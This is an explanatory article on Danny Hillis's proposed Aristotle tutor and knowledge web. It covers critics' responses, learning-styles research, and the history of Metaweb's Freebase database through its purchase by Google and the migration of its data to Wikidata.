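# Danny Hillis's "Aristotle (The Knowledge Web)": a proposed automatic tutor, the database it led to, and AI tutors since

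## The essay and the problem it addressed

In *"Aristotle" (The Knowledge Web)* (2004), the American computer scientist Danny Hillis proposed an automatic tutor, a program that would record what each person knows and plan lessons to fit. The tutor, which he named Aristotle, would draw its lessons from a shared database of concepts and explanations called the "knowledge web". Hillis later built a version of the database, but not the tutor.

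By 2000 Hillis was known for his work in parallel computing, in which many processors work on one problem at once. As a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) he designed the Connection Machine, a computer with about 64,000 processors, and in 1983 he founded the company Thinking Machines to build and sell it. In 1996 he joined Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs Disney's theme parks, as vice president for research and development. In 2000 he and a Disney colleague, Bran Ferren, set up Applied Minds, a research and development firm. His interest in teaching predated all this work. As an undergraduate he had developed computers and software for children in MIT's Logo Laboratory under Seymour Papert, who later became one of the essay's sharper critics.

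Hillis wrote the essay in the spring of 2000, as he recalled in his *Addendum to Aristotle* (2007). The literary agent John Brockman published it on 6 May 2004 on Edge, his website for exchanges among scientists and writers. Brockman explained the timing in his introduction. Money from the Markle Foundation, an American philanthropy, had let Hillis gather a group to start discussing a medical application, and Brockman thought that technology had caught up with the idea. When Hillis wrote the essay, Wikipedia did not exist and Google was a young company, but by 2004 his readers used both.

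### More knowledge than one person can hold

Hillis begins with Alexander the Great, whom he envies for having had the philosopher Aristotle as a personal tutor. In Hillis's telling, the philosopher was a valuable tutor because he knew nearly everything that anyone then knew, and because he understood which topics interested Alexander, what Alexander had already grasped, and what kinds of explanation he preferred. No living person can now match that breadth of knowledge. Scientific knowledge has grown so fast that even specialists struggle to keep up with their own fields, and everyone else has at best a general overview.

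For example, an engineer designing a critical component needs to know something about fault-tolerant design, the craft of making a system that keeps working when part of it fails. Most engineers have barely studied the subject. The engineer could hire a consultant, but does not know enough to tell what kind of specialist to look for or whether the expense is worth it. A textbook will be out of date and will assume things the engineer has forgotten or never learned, while journals are written for specialists. So the engineer gives up, designs the part without the knowledge and hopes it works.

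The knowledge in this example exists, and the engineer is able and willing to learn it, but has no route to it from what they already know. Hillis argues that schools can no longer "pre-load" students with what they will need for life. His evidence for the scale of the problem is thin, and his case rests mostly on the reader recognising the engineer's situation. He cites an unnamed survey in which 80 percent of American workers called further education important to their success, and an estimate that industry spends $60 billion a year on training.

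### The Memex and the Web

Hillis acknowledges that he took the diagnosis from Vannevar Bush's *As We May Think* (1945). Bush, an engineer who directed American military research during the Second World War, argued that the means of consulting the scientific record had fallen far behind the means of adding to it. He blamed indexing. A library files an item alphabetically or numerically, usually in one place, and a reader who has found it must leave the system and start again on a new path to find the next. Bush observed that the mind instead moves by association.

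Bush's remedy was an imaginary machine, the Memex. It was a desk with translucent screens, a keyboard and a store of microfilm so large that a user who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. Its essential feature was linking two items. The user projects them side by side and taps a key, and can then call up either one from the other by pressing a button. A series of such links makes a trail. Bush imagines a reader who wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently outdid the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. The reader links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, adds a page of his own analysis, and years later copies the whole trail for a friend to insert in another Memex. Bush expected encyclopedias to come with trails already in them, and a new profession of "trail blazers" to build trails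 for a living.

Hillis's explanatory paths, the chains of explanations that lead from what a learner knows to what the learner needs to know, closely resemble these trails. But the owner of a Memex has to choose which trail to follow, and the engineer doesn't know enough about the subject to choose well. In Hillis's scheme, the program chooses the path, using its stored record of the learner.

Nobody built the Memex, but Hillis calls the World Wide Web a rough approximation of it. He says the Web has no model of how a reader learns or what the reader already knows. Its information is "disorganized, inconsistent, and often incorrect", and it has no accepted system of review to help readers separate good information from bad. He wanted to keep the one great strength he saw in the Web, which is that anyone who can consult it can also add to it.

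### The Primer

The other model for Aristotle was the *Young Lady's Illustrated Primer*, an interactive book in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* (1995). Nell, a poor girl, receives a stolen copy when she is four. The Primer responds to her surroundings and teaches her what she needs to survive them through the adventures of a heroine called Princess Nell. It stays with her as she grows up.

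Hillis wrote that the Primer does everything Aristotle would do, but is also a friend and playmate, and guides a child's emotional as well as intellectual development. He judged such a book to be beyond the technology of the day and offered Aristotle as "a step in that direction", a limited program for mastering factual knowledge. Even Stephenson's fictional Primer relies partly on a human actress, Miranda, who performs most of the voices in Nell's copy and in effect becomes Nell's mother.

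Readers immediately noticed the resemblance to the Primer. Battelle Media's *Aristotle and the Knowledge Web*, a short notice of the essay, mentioned both the Primer and the semantic web, a plan to publish information on the Web in a form that programs can interpret.

### Computer tutors before 2000

People had been learning from computers for forty years when Hillis wrote. PLATO began in 1960 at the University of Illinois, where the engineer Donald Bitzer developed it (University of Illinois, *In memoriam*). Spicer's *In Memoriam* (2024) calls it the earliest time-shared system for computer-based education, meaning that many students could use one computer at once. By the late 1970s PLATO had several thousand terminals around the world, along with online tests, message boards and instant messaging. In 1963 IBM and Stanford University began work on a large computer-based curriculum for schools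 in California and Mississippi. In a typical early lesson, the program presented some material, asked a question and then showed the screen that the lesson's author had chosen in advance for that answer.

Intelligent tutoring systems went further by keeping a running estimate of what the student knew. The best-known family, the cognitive tutors, grew out of work that the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began in the early 1980s to test Anderson's theory of human cognition. A cognitive tutor compares each step a student takes with a model of how students solve that kind of problem, and immediately responds with a correction or a hint.

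To track the student's progress, Anderson and Albert Corbett devised a method that they called Bayesian knowledge tracing. For each skill the program stores a probability *L* that the student has mastered it. It also assumes a probability *g* that a student without the skill will guess correctly, and a probability *s* that a student with the skill will slip. After a correct answer the new estimate is

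*L*(1 − *s*) / [*L*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *L*)*g*].

If *L* is 0.4, *g* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1, one correct answer raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. The method then raises it slightly more because the student may have learned from the exercise. When the estimate is high enough, the tutor moves on.

A stored learner model was therefore not new in 2000. Cognitive tutors were already coming into use outside the laboratory, and Carnegie Learning, a Pittsburgh company, had been founded in 1998 to sell them for mathematics courses. But each tutor covered a narrow subject that specialists had analysed by hand, and it recorded only the student's skills in that course. Hillis wanted a single record that followed a person across subjects and over years. He also wanted a database where any teacher could add a single good explanation, and where evidence would accumulate about which explanations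 worked for whom.

Hillis did not make this comparison himself. He compared the knowledge web with textbooks, journals, news groups and the Web, which are all ways of publishing. He mentions PLATO only in a list of earlier schemes that, he says, "failed to achieve critical mass". PLATO is an odd entry in that list because it was a working system with thousands of terminals, while the Memex, also listed, existed only as a proposal in an essay.

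### The replies on Edge

Hillis invited Edge participants to discuss the essay, and fourteen people replied. Edge later reprinted the essay and their comments in Hillis's *The Hillis Knowledge Web* (2010). Few of them disputed that people needed better access to knowledge, but some thought search engines were already providing it. Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, asked Hillis which parts of the problem Google had shown to be easy after all. The classicist Jim O'Donnell recommended typing "cell phone fell in toilet" into Google to see how much practical experience came back. The writer Douglas Rushkoff liked the plan but wanted it to start with patients and their families, who had urgent reasons to master the research on a disease. Most of the disagreement was about the tutor.

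Papert thought that Hillis had conflated two ideas. He endorsed the idea of getting people the knowledge they need when they need it, but considered it premature to propose a program that understands a learner well enough to earn the trust Alexander gave Aristotle. In the 1960s Papert had briefly believed that an AI program too weak to do serious physics might still be good enough to teach it. He gave up that idea when he concluded that a really good teacher needs less physics than a researcher but also needs other knowledge that was just as far out of reach for AI. He wrote that automated tutors had since proved suitable for routine tasks such as vehicle repair, but not for the kind of learning Hillis had in mind.

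Papert's alternative was to improve the knowledge itself. He suggested that a country that does arithmetic in Roman numerals could build a mechanical tutor to work out why a given pupil confuses IIII with IV, or it could invent Arabic numerals and give them to everybody. The parable is good, but it assumes that a better notation can be found, which was true of arithmetic but is much less obvious for fault-tolerant design.

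Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, was blunter and asked why Hillis was "still carrying the burden of AI". He thought nobody could count on having a program that models what people know or how they learn. He also thought it would be hard to tell whether an artificial tutor worked, because its effects would be hard to isolate. He preferred to rely on people, and his example was Thinkquest, a contest in which teenagers around the world built thousands of teaching websites, the best of which were superb. But Thinkquest faltered because judging and maintaining so much material cost too much, and a knowledge web open to all authors would have had the same problem.

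The psychologist Marc Hauser pointed out that Aristotle would rely largely on quizzes to find out what people know, and that test scores measure performance rather than understanding. A student who knows the material may freeze in a multiple-choice test, and one with a photographic memory may score well without grasping the principles. Because the tutor would plan each lesson from its record of the learner, such a mistake would affect what it taught next.

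Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, offered the best answer to these doubts. She argued that the tutor need not be finished to be useful, because most adults know how they learn best and can supply some of the missing intelligence themselves by asking for a picture, an analogy or the authority behind a claim. This considerably lowers the demands on the learner model, but it does not help with misconceptions that learners do not know they have and so cannot report. The Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner pointed out that people come to a subject with misconceptions that resist correction, which he called the major insight of cognitive science into education. Unless the tutor confronts these, he argued, it may raise test scores without improving understanding.

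Gardner also questioned the project's purpose. He wrote that a tutor that helps people learn some things more efficiently is "a drop in the bucket" compared with the growth of knowledge, and that people have a greater need for ways to decide what not to learn. He also thought the design left too many decisions to the tutor, because people learn most effectively by raising their own questions and grappling with them. Hillis's design did let learners interrupt, ask for examples or wander off the lesson plan, but the program would still create the plan.

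Another concern was motivation, since Gardner expected Aristotle to work best for people who already wanted to learn. Roger Schank, an AI researcher who had turned to education, made the same point about schools, where most children wonder why they have to take physics at all. He thought the knowledge web would be a valuable support for students working on realistic tasks but of little use in schools as they were. Hillis's plan in the essay partly meets this objection. He proposed to begin with adults in industry, government and the military, because adults usually study something they want or need to know. But he also expected the system to spread to colleges and eventually to elementary schools, where the objection would still fully apply.

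The physicist Freeman Dyson described a case that the appeal to motivated adults does not address. His first student at Cambridge, a Mr. F., needed to pass an easy mathematics examination. Dyson tutored him patiently for many hours each week, and Mr. F. was willing, but he could not answer a single question in the examination. Dyson doubted that Aristotle could have taught him any better. One case cannot show how well tutoring works in general, but this one counts against the hope that individual attention is all a struggling student lacks.

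Kai Krause, a software designer, suggested that Hillis drop the tutor, the hardest part, and wrote that the data alone "would be amazing if only it existed". Hillis came to a similar view, and in the 2007 addendum he credited his friends' comments, including those on Edge, with helping him see that building a tutor and a knowledge base at once "would be biting off way too much".

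## How Aristotle was meant to teach

Hillis sketched the design for general readers in the essay, and *Knowledge web* (Hillis and Ferren, 2009) describes the same system in the detail that a patent requires. Hillis and Ferren filed the application in April 2002. The United States patent office granted it in March 2009 as number 7,502,770, and by then it belonged to Metaweb, a company Hillis had co-founded.

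The essay divides Aristotle into three components: the tutor, the authoring tool and the knowledge web. The patent divides the same system into four: a knowledge base, a learner model with its tutor, a set of user tools, and a backend system.

| Essay | Patent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor, also called the browser | Learner model and tutor, plus the viewing tool | Keeps the record of the learner, selects explanations and displays them |
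| Authoring tool | Authoring tool (grouped with the viewing tool as "user tools") | Lets people add explanations and paths |
| Knowledge web | Knowledge base and backend system | Holds the explanations and their links, and finds them across many servers |

The patent's first claim covers the database, viewing tool, tutor and authoring tool together. A later claim covers a form of the knowledge web that has a database and viewing tool but no tutor.

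### What the knowledge web would contain

The basic unit is the explanation, a piece of content that helps someone understand a topic, such as a page of text, a film or an interactive program. A topic is a group of concepts that people would learn together, and it often contains smaller topics. The smallest, which Hillis and Ferren call a testable unit, is a single item that can be tested with one question. Each explanation links to the topics it explains and to the topics a learner must already know to follow it. A path is a sequence of explanations and questions that branches depending on the learner's answers.

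Hillis's example of a topic is Kepler's third law, which links how long a planet takes to orbit the Sun with how far away it is: the time squared rises in proportion to the distance cubed. A planet four times as far out takes eight times as long to orbit, because 4³ and 8² are both 64. The knowledge web would connect the law to demonstrations, supporting experiments, diagrams, the story of its discovery and explanations in terms of other concepts. A student who loves calculus and is familiar with angular momentum might get a mathematical derivation, while another might get a picture or a simulation.

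People would write all of these explanations and the paths between them. The program would only select from what they had written, whereas a tutor built on a large language model writes its own explanations. Hillis could call Aristotle feasible in 2000 because of this restriction. Once people have supplied the prerequisite links, a program can work backwards from what a learner wants to know to what the learner already knows, without understanding any physics.

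In its simplest form, the tutor would just follow a human teacher's instructions on how to teach a subject to a certain type of person. This is close to the computer lessons of the 1960s. Hillis added the idea that the program could build a lesson from explanations by authors who had never worked together.

Hillis and Ferren planned to store the material as a labelled graph, in which items of content are nodes joined by named links. The content could be on many servers, each with its own access rules, and a registry would record where to find every item and its annotations.

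### One lesson, step by step

The essay's main example is an engineer who needs to learn about fault-tolerant design. Aristotle would first ask how much time the engineer has and how much detail they want, then show a map of what there is to learn. It would draw the map by comparing what the task requires with its record of the engineer, built up over long use. The requirements would be available because many engineers have faced the same problem and teachers have identified the key concepts many times. In the patent, the map looks like a landscape. Its colours show the learner's level and the importance of each topic, and it marks the routes that this learner and others have taken.

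The record will have gaps, so the engineer can tell Aristotle what they learned elsewhere. Hillis thought Aristotle might accept this without checking, but would more likely quiz them on a few key concepts.

Hillis does not list those concepts, but redundancy would presumably be among them. A designer can run three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote, so that a fault in one copy does no harm. An explanation of this technique might require elementary probability, because the benefit depends on the copies not all failing together. An engineer who has forgotten probability would have to review it first.

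Aristotle then looks for a chain of explanations from what the engineer knows to what they need. Where possible it uses paths that great teachers have laid down, and it adds side paths and examples to suit the engineer's interest. During the lesson it asks questions to make the engineer think and to check that the explanations are working. If an explanation fails, Aristotle tries another. Hillis does not explain how the program would tell whether a wrong answer came from a poor explanation or from a tired or distracted learner.

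When the engineer has learned the material, the program updates the learner model so that later lessons can build on it. It also updates the knowledge web. If an explanation keeps raising the same question, Aristotle records this and uses it to plan other people's lessons. The information eventually reaches the author, who can improve the explanation. Hillis and Ferren wanted to collect some of this feedback with almost no effort from the learner. In one version, pressing the forward or back button counts as a vote on the explanation.

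The order of the explanations matters as much as their quality. Hillis's example is a short film in which the physicist Richard Feynman explains Bell's inequality, a limit on how strongly measurements on separated particles could agree if quantum mechanics were wrong in a particular way. Most people have no interest in the subject, and most quantum physicists already know it too well to learn much from the film. But a student who has just mastered the prerequisites may find the film startling and make better sense of what they recently learned. A search engine can find the film, but it needs something like a learner model to judge when to show it. Aristotle might interrupt a lesson to show it if the learner was close to understanding something important and enjoyed such distractions.

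### Choosing between two paths

Hillis gives no algorithm for choosing a path, so the numbers and the rule in this example are only illustrative. Suppose the knowledge web has two paths to Kepler's third law. The first has two steps: an explanation of angular momentum, which has worked for 90 percent of similar students, and a calculus derivation, which has worked for 50 percent. The second has three steps: a table of planetary distances and periods, a simulation, and an example of a planet four times as far from the Sun as another. Each of these three steps has worked for 80 percent.

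If a path succeeds only when every step succeeds, and the steps are independent, the chances of success are:

- calculus path: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- three-step path: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The program picks the longer path. Suppose the feedback shows that students get stuck at the same line of the derivation. The author rewrites it, and the derivation's success rate rises to 0.6. The calculus path now has a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the program switches to it.

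A second derivation would help even more than the rewrite. If the original still works for half the students and a new one works for half of the rest, three in four students will understand the step, and the chance of completing the whole path is about 0.68. Aristotle's method of trying another explanation therefore depends on having several good ones for the same idea.

The example also shows how much data the method would need. The calculus path becomes the better choice when the derivation's success rate passes about 0.57. With results from only 20 students, a measured rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11, which is too large to show whether the true rate is above 0.57. Reducing the standard error to half the difference between 0.5 and 0.57 takes about 200 students. They would also have to be similar, since a rate measured on people who love calculus is a poor guide for anyone else.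 A popular topic such as Kepler's law could attract that many learners, but many specialised engineering topics could not, and Hillis expected to start with those.

### Publishing, certification and payment

Teachers who have found a good way to explain one idea can't easily publish it, because writing a textbook or a curriculum is a major undertaking. With the authoring tool, any teacher could publish a single explanation about as easily as they could make a Web page. Hillis expected the first content to come from existing textbooks, curriculum materials and Web pages.

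Readers could attach comments and links to an explanation without altering it, and rate its accuracy, usefulness and suitability for children of different ages. An authority such as the National Academy of Sciences or Encyclopaedia Britannica could certify an explanation as correct, and a learner could choose to accept only certified material. Hillis hoped this would keep the Web's openness and add the quality control it lacked.

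To support this scheme, the patent allows authors to publish under a pen name, or anonymously as long as the system identifies them as anonymous. The registration server would keep a coded signature of each explanation, which would show if anyone had since changed the content, such as an author rewriting an explanation after an authority had approved it. But the feedback in Hillis's design encourages authors to keep rewriting, and an authority would presumably have to review each new version, so certification would probably lag behind the best material.

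Hillis wanted to allow several ways of paying authors, including subscriptions, charges for each use and fees for certification. He thought it might work particularly well for students to pay a fixed subscription and for the system to divide the income among authors according to how much students used their work. He compared this to ASCAP, an American society that collects royalties for songwriters. Students could study as much as they liked at no extra cost, and authors would still have a reason to write something useful. However, the essay treats use as a measure of usefulness. An entertaining explanation that left students confused would earn more than a dull one that worked, unless payments also depended on results.

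Much of the material would probably be free. Public funds might pay for elementary school materials, and companies might pay for materials to train their staff and customers. Consultants might publish explanations to advertise their services. Universities could give away course materials and charge for teaching and certification. Employers could use the system for hiring by mapping the knowledge a new employee would need.

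Hillis planned to start with adults and leave schools until last because of funding as well as motivation. He wrote that the ways of paying for adult education are often "more rational and less politically charged" than those for children. He ranked the military as the second market, after industry and government, because it educates more adults than any other single organisation.

### The limits Hillis set

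Aristotle was meant to teach factual knowledge. Hillis wrote that it would be of little use for learning to ride a bicycle or tell a joke, and would not replace hands-on experience or the enthusiasm and wisdom of a great teacher. In schools, he wanted it to take over the routine work of presenting information, so teachers would have more time for discussion and for individual pupils.

Hillis chose an engineering example because he considered most engineering knowledge straightforward and factual, and he thought similar techniques would work for history and mathematics. This seems optimistic even for engineering. An engineer can learn as a fact that three circuits can outvote a faulty one, but deciding whether a particular component justifies the extra cost and weight takes judgement, which is harder to test with a quiz. Aristotle could still teach the engineer enough to know which specialist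 to call.

### Should teaching match a learning style?

Aristotle would record each person's learning style, which Hillis described as a preference for pictures or stories, examples or abstractions. In the patent, the tutor presents information in the format closest to the learner's preferred style. Matching teaching to learning styles has been a popular idea in education for decades, but the evidence for it is weak.

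Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) made the classic challenge in *Learning Styles*. They agreed that people have preferences about how to receive information, but asked whether people learn more when teachers follow those preferences. To test this, an experimenter has to group learners by style, randomly assign the members of each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The theory is supported only if different methods work best for different groups. Suppose visual learners score 80 with pictures and 60 with words, while verbal learners score 70 with pictures and 60 with words. Both groups did better with pictures, so the teacher should use pictures for everyone. Identifying each learner's style would be useful only if the verbal learners had done better with words. Pashler and colleagues found "virtually no evidence" of this pattern. Few studies could have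 detected it, and several of those that could had contradicted the theory.

Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have produced different averages. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matching improved learning by 0.31 standard deviations. Taken at face value, that is a small but real benefit. But only 11 of the 42 learning measures showed the crossover, and only five of the studies met the researchers' quality standards.

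One experiment in their data shows how the average can mislead. The experimenters asked some students to picture a series of statements and others to think about how the statements would sound. Matched instruction raised visual learners' scores by 2.13 standard deviations and lowered auditory learners' scores by 2.87. Picturing the statements worked better for both groups, so knowing a student's style would not have helped. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger concluded that the benefits of matching were too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use. Removing irrelevant material from a lesson has about the same effect and doesn't require diagnosing the learner.

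The newest synthesis is less favourable still. It draws on 17 meta-analyses and puts the effect of matching teaching to learning styles at 0.04 standard deviations, close to zero, according to Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). The researchers argue that studies with more encouraging results often confuse learning styles with learning strategies, which teachers can teach to anyone. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that reviews research for schools, found no studies that met its criteria when it last updated its review in October 2025.

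An experiment published in October 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Another new study, another blow to the learning styles myth* (De Bruyckere, 2026) reports that Marietta Papadatou-Pastou and colleagues taught 194 pupils aged 10 to 12 about weather and climate using pictures, sound or both. Matching the format to a pupil's style made no difference, and pupils on average did best with both together. The styles pupils thought they had also corresponded poorly with their questionnaire results. The tests came immediately after each lesson, so the experiment did not measure what pupils remembered later.

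Most of this research concerns visual and auditory learners, and much less of it examines a preference for stories or abstractions. Pashler and colleagues warned that many versions of the theory remained untested. Hillis's version therefore lacks support, although the evidence does not rule it out.

Removing this feature would do little damage to Aristotle. Pashler and colleagues accept that the best teaching for a person depends on what that person already knows, and the Feynman example relies on this. In the Kepler example, the student's familiarity with angular momentum is a good reason to choose the derivation, even if a love of calculus is not. Preferences might still affect whether people enjoy a lesson enough to continue. But always giving people the format they preferred would provide no evidence of whether another would have taught them more, so Aristotle would sometimes have to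 choose the format at random.

### Would enough people write the explanations?

Hillis considered the knowledge web the hardest of the three components to create. He thought the task was so large that only a great many volunteers and paid authors, publishing directly to one another, could plausibly do it. He expected them to contribute mainly because newsgroups and Web pages had shown that people like to share what they know, even without payment, once they no longer need a publisher. Authors would have to write only one explanation at a time and would be offered recognition or money in return.

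This is good evidence that people would write explanations, but weaker evidence that they would link them. A Web author can publish a page and leave readers to work out what they need to know first. In the patent, an author registering a piece may have to supply information including the topics it explains, its prerequisites and the level of expertise required in each. This work is tedious and mostly benefits other people. Hillis and Ferren planned to make it easier with a tool that would suggest topics, but the author would still have to choose among them. A teacher who knows a subject well may also forget how much a beginner has to know.

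Gaps would be a more serious problem for Aristotle than for an encyclopedia, which is still useful with half its articles missing. If a path is missing a step, the learner may be unable to continue. To address this, Hillis proposed starting in a few narrow areas where someone had a reason to pay for complete coverage. He imagined Cisco, which makes network equipment, publishing everything a customer needs to know to configure and maintain its routers. Such a company could pay its own staff to write the explanations and add the links instead of waiting for volunteers.

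## Metaweb and Freebase: building the database without the tutor

Even without the tutor, Hillis struggled to fund the knowledge web. The dot-com boom had collapsed, and he recalled in his 2007 addendum that money for anything to do with networks became scarce. In the same years Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger, who had started a carefully edited free encyclopedia called Nupedia, put up what became Wikipedia, a website where anyone could draft material for Nupedia. Hillis thought the success of Wikipedia and Google eventually made ambitious projects respectable again.

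Hillis gave a slightly different history in a 2016 interview for Web of Stories' *Freebase*. He said he had first built the database to help intelligence agencies organise their information. When he concluded that they would never get around to it, he carried on by himself for what he called "this education project", which had no real budget.

In 2005 Applied Minds spun the work off as a company, Metaweb, according to Xconomy's *Google Gets A Second Brain, Changing Everything About Search* (2012). Hillis founded it with Veda Hlubinka-Cook, a product designer whom sources of the time call Robert Cook, and John Giannandrea, an engineer who had worked at Netscape. Hillis recruited Giannandrea after slipping an abstract drawing of the idea into a conference talk about robots to see whether anyone would notice. Giannandrea telephoned to ask whether it meant what he thought it did. Venture capital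 firms put in $15 million in 2006 and led a further round of $42.5 million in 2008. Metaweb launched its database, Freebase, in March 2007.

### Why Wikipedia would not do

By then Wikipedia was a huge free store of knowledge, and Hillis had to explain why the world needed another. He answered that people write Wikipedia for other people to read, so it mixes information with its presentation. An article may mention in the middle of a paragraph that Jupiter takes about 12 years to orbit the Sun. A reader will find this easily, but a program ranking the planets by orbital period must first interpret the sentence. If a database holds the number itself, a program can put it in a table, a diagram or a sentence, whichever suits the person asking. *A Platform for Scalable, Collaborative, Structured Information Integration*, a 2007 paper by Metaweb engineers Bollacker, Tufts and colleagues, likewise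 lists the mixing of meaning with display among the main faults of the Web.

The argument is sound for facts but fits explanations badly, because an explanation depends on its wording, order and examples. In the essay, people would write the explanations and the program would choose among them, whereas in the addendum, people supply information and the computer generates the presentation. Hillis called this the essay's key idea "in retrospect", but it changes the design considerably. A tutor working from the new database would have to compose its own explanations, which programs of 2007 could not do well.

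Hillis wrote that Freebase had "none of the artificial intelligence described in the essay" and called it very primitive. Giannandrea told Xconomy that Metaweb had "explicitly avoided hard problems about reasoning" and just wanted a data set big enough to be useful. He complained that earlier attempts to organise knowledge for computers had no way to represent a roller coaster or a cocktail recipe.

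### How Freebase stored knowledge

Freebase was a knowledge graph. Each node, called a topic, stood for one thing or idea, such as the city of Vancouver or the number pi. A topic had a single identifier, even if people used several names for it. It could have several types, and each type had a list of properties that topics of that type would probably have. A property held either a plain value, such as a date, or a link to another topic.

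In Web of Stories' *Freebase pioneers semantic search*, Hillis uses Arnold Schwarzenegger to show how one entry could have several types. His entry should list a party and offices held as a politician, roles as a film actor, and prizes as an athlete. Links ran both ways, so entering Maria Shriver as his wife also recorded him as her husband. The types formed no hierarchy, so "film actor" was not a subtype of "person", since dogs and robots also act in films.

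Metaweb stored its data in a graph instead of the usual tables because it could not know in advance what people would want to record. Giannandrea's example is a database of a million people with their dates and places of birth. Adding dates of death to a table that already holds data is awkward, but a graph only needs a new kind of link. Some facts need more than one link. A city's population means little without a date, so Freebase grouped the two in what Google's documentation calls a compound value type.

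Anyone with an account could add topics, types and properties, although Metaweb's staff decided which types joined the shared set. Users who disagreed could enter contradictory properties. Freebase could reverse any edit, and it recorded who made each entry so that other people could filter out contributors they distrusted.

Programs could read and write the data. A query was a partly completed form. In one of Metaweb's examples, a program submits a form for a musical artist named The Police with the list of albums left empty, and Freebase returns the form with the albums filled in.

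### Kepler's third law as data

Kepler's third law, Hillis's example of a topic in the knowledge web, might look like this in such a database. The property names are illustrative.

| Topic | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler's third law | Type | Scientific law |
| Kepler's third law | Discovered by | Johannes Kepler |
| Kepler's third law | Year published | 1619 |
| Kepler's third law | Applies to | Planetary orbits |
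| Jupiter | Distance from the Sun | 5.20 times Earth's |
| Jupiter | Orbital period | 11.86 years |

A program could use these facts to find out what else Kepler discovered, or to collect the distance and period of every planet. It could also check the law by confirming that 5.20³ and 11.86² are both about 141. The facts would be enough to produce the table of planetary data that might open a lesson.

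The rest of the lesson would be missing. None of these facts explains why a distant planet takes longer to go round. The database would link the law to its discoverer but not to its prerequisites, so it wouldn't show that a student needs angular momentum before attempting the derivation. It would also have no record of which explanations had worked and for whom, and no learner model to show where a particular student should start.

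Freebase lacked a tutor mainly because Metaweb was aiming at something else, not because of the database's format. Freebase could store texts, images and software alongside the graph, and any user could have created a property called "prerequisite". Learners' records would have had to stay private, but a separate program could have kept them. In *Freebase*, Bollacker, Cook and Tufts (2007) list the intended users as people with data to contribute, people building applications, and researchers, but do not include teachers or students.

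### Who filled the database

Metaweb loaded whatever public data it could find rather than waiting for volunteers. Its sources included Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook and MusicBrainz, an open database of recorded music. By 2008 Freebase had more than 125 million tuples, or individual stored statements, and over 4,000 types, according to *Freebase* (Bollacker, Paritosh and colleagues, 2008).

Making sure that each thing appeared only once in the database took the most work. A new entry for "Harrison Ford" might match any of ten people with that name. Knowing that he is a film actor narrows the choice, and a year of birth may settle it. Users could mark two topics as duplicates, and other people or programs would later merge them.

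Hillis had expected volunteers to share scientific information. Instead, he said in 2016, scientists tended to hold on to their data sets, while enthusiasts happily entered opera casts, buildings and television shows. The finished database partly fits this account. In *From Freebase to Wikidata*, Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues (2016) counted 48 million topics in the last version. About 41 percent were musical recordings (11.3 million) or standard versions of pieces of music (8.3 million), but many of these probably came from bulk imports rather than volunteers.

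Hillis's experience is discouraging for the knowledge web, which was supposed to begin with engineering and other technical subjects. Contributing to Freebase was also much easier than contributing to the knowledge web would have been. A Freebase user could record that people use dandelion to treat dyspepsia by typing a few letters and choosing from a menu, while an expert would need much longer to write a good explanation of dyspepsia.

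### Google's purchase and the Knowledge Graph

Metaweb gave its data away and, as Hillis admits, had no real business model. It earned some money from software tools and custom work, including a database for the *Wall Street Journal*. Its most eager users were search engine companies, whose software matched words without any record of what the words referred to. Hillis says a search engine could not identify the Washington Redskins as a football team, and so could not select suitable advertisements.

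Google had the same difficulty with search results. A person who types "Taj Mahal" may want the mausoleum, the blues musician or a nearby restaurant, and by about 2009 Google's engineers had concluded that statistics on words would not show which. On 16 July 2010 Google bought Metaweb for an undisclosed sum. Associated Press' *Google buys Metaweb to 'improve search'* (2010) reported that Freebase then described more than 12 million things. Amit Singhal, who oversaw the search engineers, considered this "a toy" compared with the real world, but he wanted Metaweb's way of representing things and its process for adding more. Giannandrea's reason to sell was that Metaweb could not load all the world's knowledge at once and did not know what to load first, whereas Google could see what people were searching for.

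In May 2012 Google announced the Knowledge Graph, which supplies the boxes of facts that appear beside search results. It already held more than 500 million objects, and Google (2012) named Freebase, Wikipedia and the CIA World Factbook as public sources for it. By December it had 570 million, compared with 24 million in Freebase. Giannandrea said it grew faster because Google already had huge databases of products and places, and because his team could see from its search logs which gaps to fill next.

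The Knowledge Graph carried out part of the 2007 plan on an enormous scale. Hillis told Big Think that a Google map is in effect a custom rendering of a piece of the graph for one person's purpose. This is what he meant by separating information from presentation. But Aristotle was meant to adapt to what a person understood, and the map adapts only to what they ask for.

### Closure and the move to Wikidata

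Clint Boulton reported for eWeek at the time of the sale that Google said it planned to keep Freebase free and open. Hillis says he got a promise of three years. Google accepted edits for nearly five years, although contributors complained that important import tools had stopped working and that the promised replacements never came.

Google announced in December 2014 that it would close Freebase. The Wikimedia movement had launched its own open database, Wikidata, in 2012. Writing for the Knowledge Graph team in *Announcement*, Douglas (2014) explained that Wikidata was growing fast, had an active community and was better suited to lead an open database project. Freebase stopped accepting edits on 31 March 2015. Its website and programming interfaces were due to close that June but stayed up until 2 May 2016 because a replacement service was late. In *So long and thanks for all the data!*,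 Douglas (2016) promised to leave copies of the data online indefinitely.

Moving the data to Wikidata was difficult. Wikidata's editors wanted a source for each statement, and Freebase usually had none. It recorded which user had entered a fact, but not where the user had found it. Google searched the Web for pages to cite, and most of the pages contained the facts, but many were social network profiles, shopping reviews or file-sharing sites. Freebase also contained errors, such as classifying the city of Boston as a person. Wikidata's editors decided against a wholesale import, and Google built a tool that let volunteers approve or reject one statement at a time.

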